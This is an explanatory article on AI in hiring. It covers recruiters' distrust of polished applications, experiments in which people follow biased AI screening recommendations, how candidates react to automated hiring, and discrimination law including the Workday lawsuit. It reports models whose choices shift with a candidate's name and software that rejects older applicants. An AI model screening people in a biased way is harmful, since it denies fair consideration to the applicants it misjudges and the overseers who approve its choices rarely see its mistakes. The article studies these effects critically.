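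A short record may also give a model's biases more influence. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which researchers tested three models on more than 554 real résumés. Changing the candidate's name affected the models' choices most when the résumé was short, presumably because it contained less other information.

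Automation could also help newcomers if it measures what they can do. Avery and colleagues conclude that their AI interview assessment picked up soft skills and potential that human recruiters missed. An applicant with no track record would do better if an employer replaced the cover letter with a test rather than with references.

### When a good application looks suspicious

Several recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they were now suspicious of résumés that matched the job exactly. "There's no such thing as a perfect candidate," one said. Another considered words in bold a "yellow flag" and wondered whether such a résumé came from a real person or a bot.

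Recruiters have some reason to worry. In a survey reported in Greenhouse's *The recruiter's edge in AI-driven hiring*, 91% of recruiters said they had spotted or suspected deception by a candidate in the past year, and 31% said they had seen a different person turn up for an interview. The first figure is a poor measure of how common deception is, because it includes suspicions that may have been wrong. Greenhouse also sells products to employers who have this worry.

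Suspicion does more harm because recruiters are not good at recognizing AI text. The admissions officers that Isley and colleagues tested often suspected human-written essays, and Abbas Nejad and colleagues' recruiters could only guess which text was AI-written. An honest applicant who has carefully matched a résumé to the job can therefore lose out for doing what career advisers have long recommended.

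Two-sided use makes this worse because the employer's model and the recruiter may favor opposite kinds of letters. The models that Pagan and colleagues tested gave much higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement. An applicant who stays close to the advertisement may get past the model but put off the recruiter, while a letter written more freely may never reach the recruiter. Applicants usually can't find out whether a model or a person will read their letter first, or whether a person will read it at all.

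Some of the recruiters had responded by relying on "gut instinct" and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture. That may be reasonable if the documents no longer mean much, but judging culture fit is a well-known way for prejudice to enter hiring. One recruiter admitted that her bias affected all her company's hiring and that she had mixed feelings about it.

### Recruiters who approve a model's choices

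Most of the recruiters insisted that they made the decisions, but their descriptions of their work suggest they often had less influence than they thought. One said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% of applicants that a bot had approved, but still felt in control because the bot did what she told it to. Another saw no need to double-check which candidates her office's AI filtered out.

The models had often shaped the decision much earlier. Recruiters used them to draft the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and then to summarize the interviews for the hiring manager. One recruiter said hardly anyone went back to the transcripts. A manager who reads only the summary may make every final choice and never learn what the model left out.

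Not all the recruiters had chosen to use AI. One recruiter's company had made using more AI a goal for the coming year, and others feared falling behind colleagues or competitors. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills. If recruiters rarely judge applications themselves, they may become less able to notice when a model has judged one badly.

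### Do people correct a model's recommendations?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four simulated screening tasks each, one without help and three with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. In each task, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The main candidates were about equally qualified, and their names and memberships indicated whether they were White, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

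Participants chose White and other candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations always favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias before the task made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job.

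This is a demanding test of independence because the candidates were equally good, and following the AI's recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. Participants might have resisted more if the AI had recommended someone clearly worse. They also were not professional recruiters and had no real job to fill.

Professionals did resist more in an experiment by the European Commission's research center, but this did not prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that applicant had done well in an earlier task. One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender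 and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans.

Participants often ignored both AIs. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. The advice still affected whom they chose. People deciding alone tended to favor women, but those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favored men. The researchers had warned participants with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's.

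People deferred to a model at different rates in the two experiments, probably because the professionals had real differences between applicants to consider and their own opinions about them. In both experiments, though, a biased model made human decisions more biased. Having a person approve each decision changes some of a model's choices, but there is little reason to expect the changed choices to be the mistaken ones.

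Better models may not stop people from missing an AI's mistakes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. A very good AI makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives people less reason to pay attention, so they are less likely to catch the ones it does make.

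Oversight should work better when the person has information that didn't come from the model. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an example at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters analyze each job ad, assess the AI's suggestions and add candidates from their own searches.

Checking the rejections would help too, because a recruiter who sees only the applicants a model approved can't discover the good ones it rejected. If 6% of its rejections were mistakes, a recruiter who read 50 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. This would take an hour or two, and the recruiter would learn more about the model than by approving every name on its shortlist.

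### How candidates respond to machines

Many people avoid automated hiring if they can. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Those who learned that an AI would match them with employers were about a quarter less likely to take part than those who expected a person to do the matching or had no information about it. The study's full title suggests that one reason may be how much competition jobseekers expect when AI is involved. They might reasonably think that a system that makes applying easier for them also makes it easier for everyone else.

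The recorded interviews that Avery and colleagues studied put off many applicants, but in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment most applicants given the choice preferred an AI interviewer. The applicants in that experiment had already applied and had to be interviewed either way, and they may also have valued being able to do the interview at any hour. People may therefore object less to the machine itself than to doing extra work before an employer has shown any interest in them.

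If disclosing the use of AI discourages applicants, employers have a reason not to disclose it. Applicants would then lose the chance to decide whether to apply to an employer that uses AI, and employers that disclosed it would lose applicants to those that didn't.

### Many applicants never had a human reader

Even before language models, many applications were never read by a person, though complaints about automated screening often assume that they would have been. In the recruitment experiment by Aka and colleagues, even the traditional method began with software ranking the résumés, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers on Freelancer.com receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. An employer in a hurry will probably look at only some of them.

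Suppose an employer receives 300 applications, 30 of them from strong candidates, and a recruiter has time to read 50. If she reads the first 50 to arrive, she will see about five of the strong candidates. Now suppose a model first passes 80% of the strong candidates and 20% of the others. That leaves 78 applications, and the first 50 of them will include about 15 strong candidates. A strong candidate's chance of reaching a human reader rises from 17% to 51%, even though the model makes many mistakes.

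The candidates it misjudges are worse off, though. When reading depends on who applies first, bad luck with one employer doesn't affect a candidate's chances with the next, and someone who applies for 20 such jobs has a 97% chance that a person will read at least one of her applications. If all 20 employers use the same model and it consistently underrates her, no one will read any of them. This is a serious concern when a few suppliers serve much of the market, and a reason for employers to use different models or read some applications at random.

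### Legal rights in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Employers can try to avoid this rule by having a person approve the model's choices, but that may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A recruiter who passes along a bot's selection "almost blindly" could be in a similar position, though the case concerned loans, not hiring.

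The EU's AI Act goes further. It treats software that selects job applicants or students as high-risk and requires effective human oversight. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but amendments in force by late July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment and education among the areas affected. Applicants therefore can't rely on these duties yet. A separate directive requires human oversight of automated systems that manage people who work through online platforms. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law.

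In the United States, applicants have mostly relied on discrimination law. An early case was simple because the rule was explicit. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

The leading current case is harder because nobody outside the company knows exactly how the software ranks people. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday doesn't hire the applicants it screens, so the court first had to decide whether it could be liable. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment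 agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent. If that view prevails, suppliers could be responsible for screening across many employers.

In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. It found that Mobley had met the required standard, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar." Other applicants aged 40 or over could join until March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. The claim concerns disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral procedure rejects one group more often. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law protects only existing employees from disparate impact, not applicants.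 According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing the case decided the opposite in 2017.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that the law did not cover people outside California who were applying for jobs outside the state, but People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge thought the law could apply to conduct at the company's California headquarters. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits, so the court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

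None of these laws directly protects someone whose application scored badly because she wrote it herself. She could try to show that a preference for model-written text harms a protected group, but the difference between groups might be too small. Suppose 60% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones use a language model, and the employer's software passes 30% of model-written applications and 20% of the others. The software would then pass 26% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. The older group's rate is 92% of the younger group's, and American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when that figure is below 80%.
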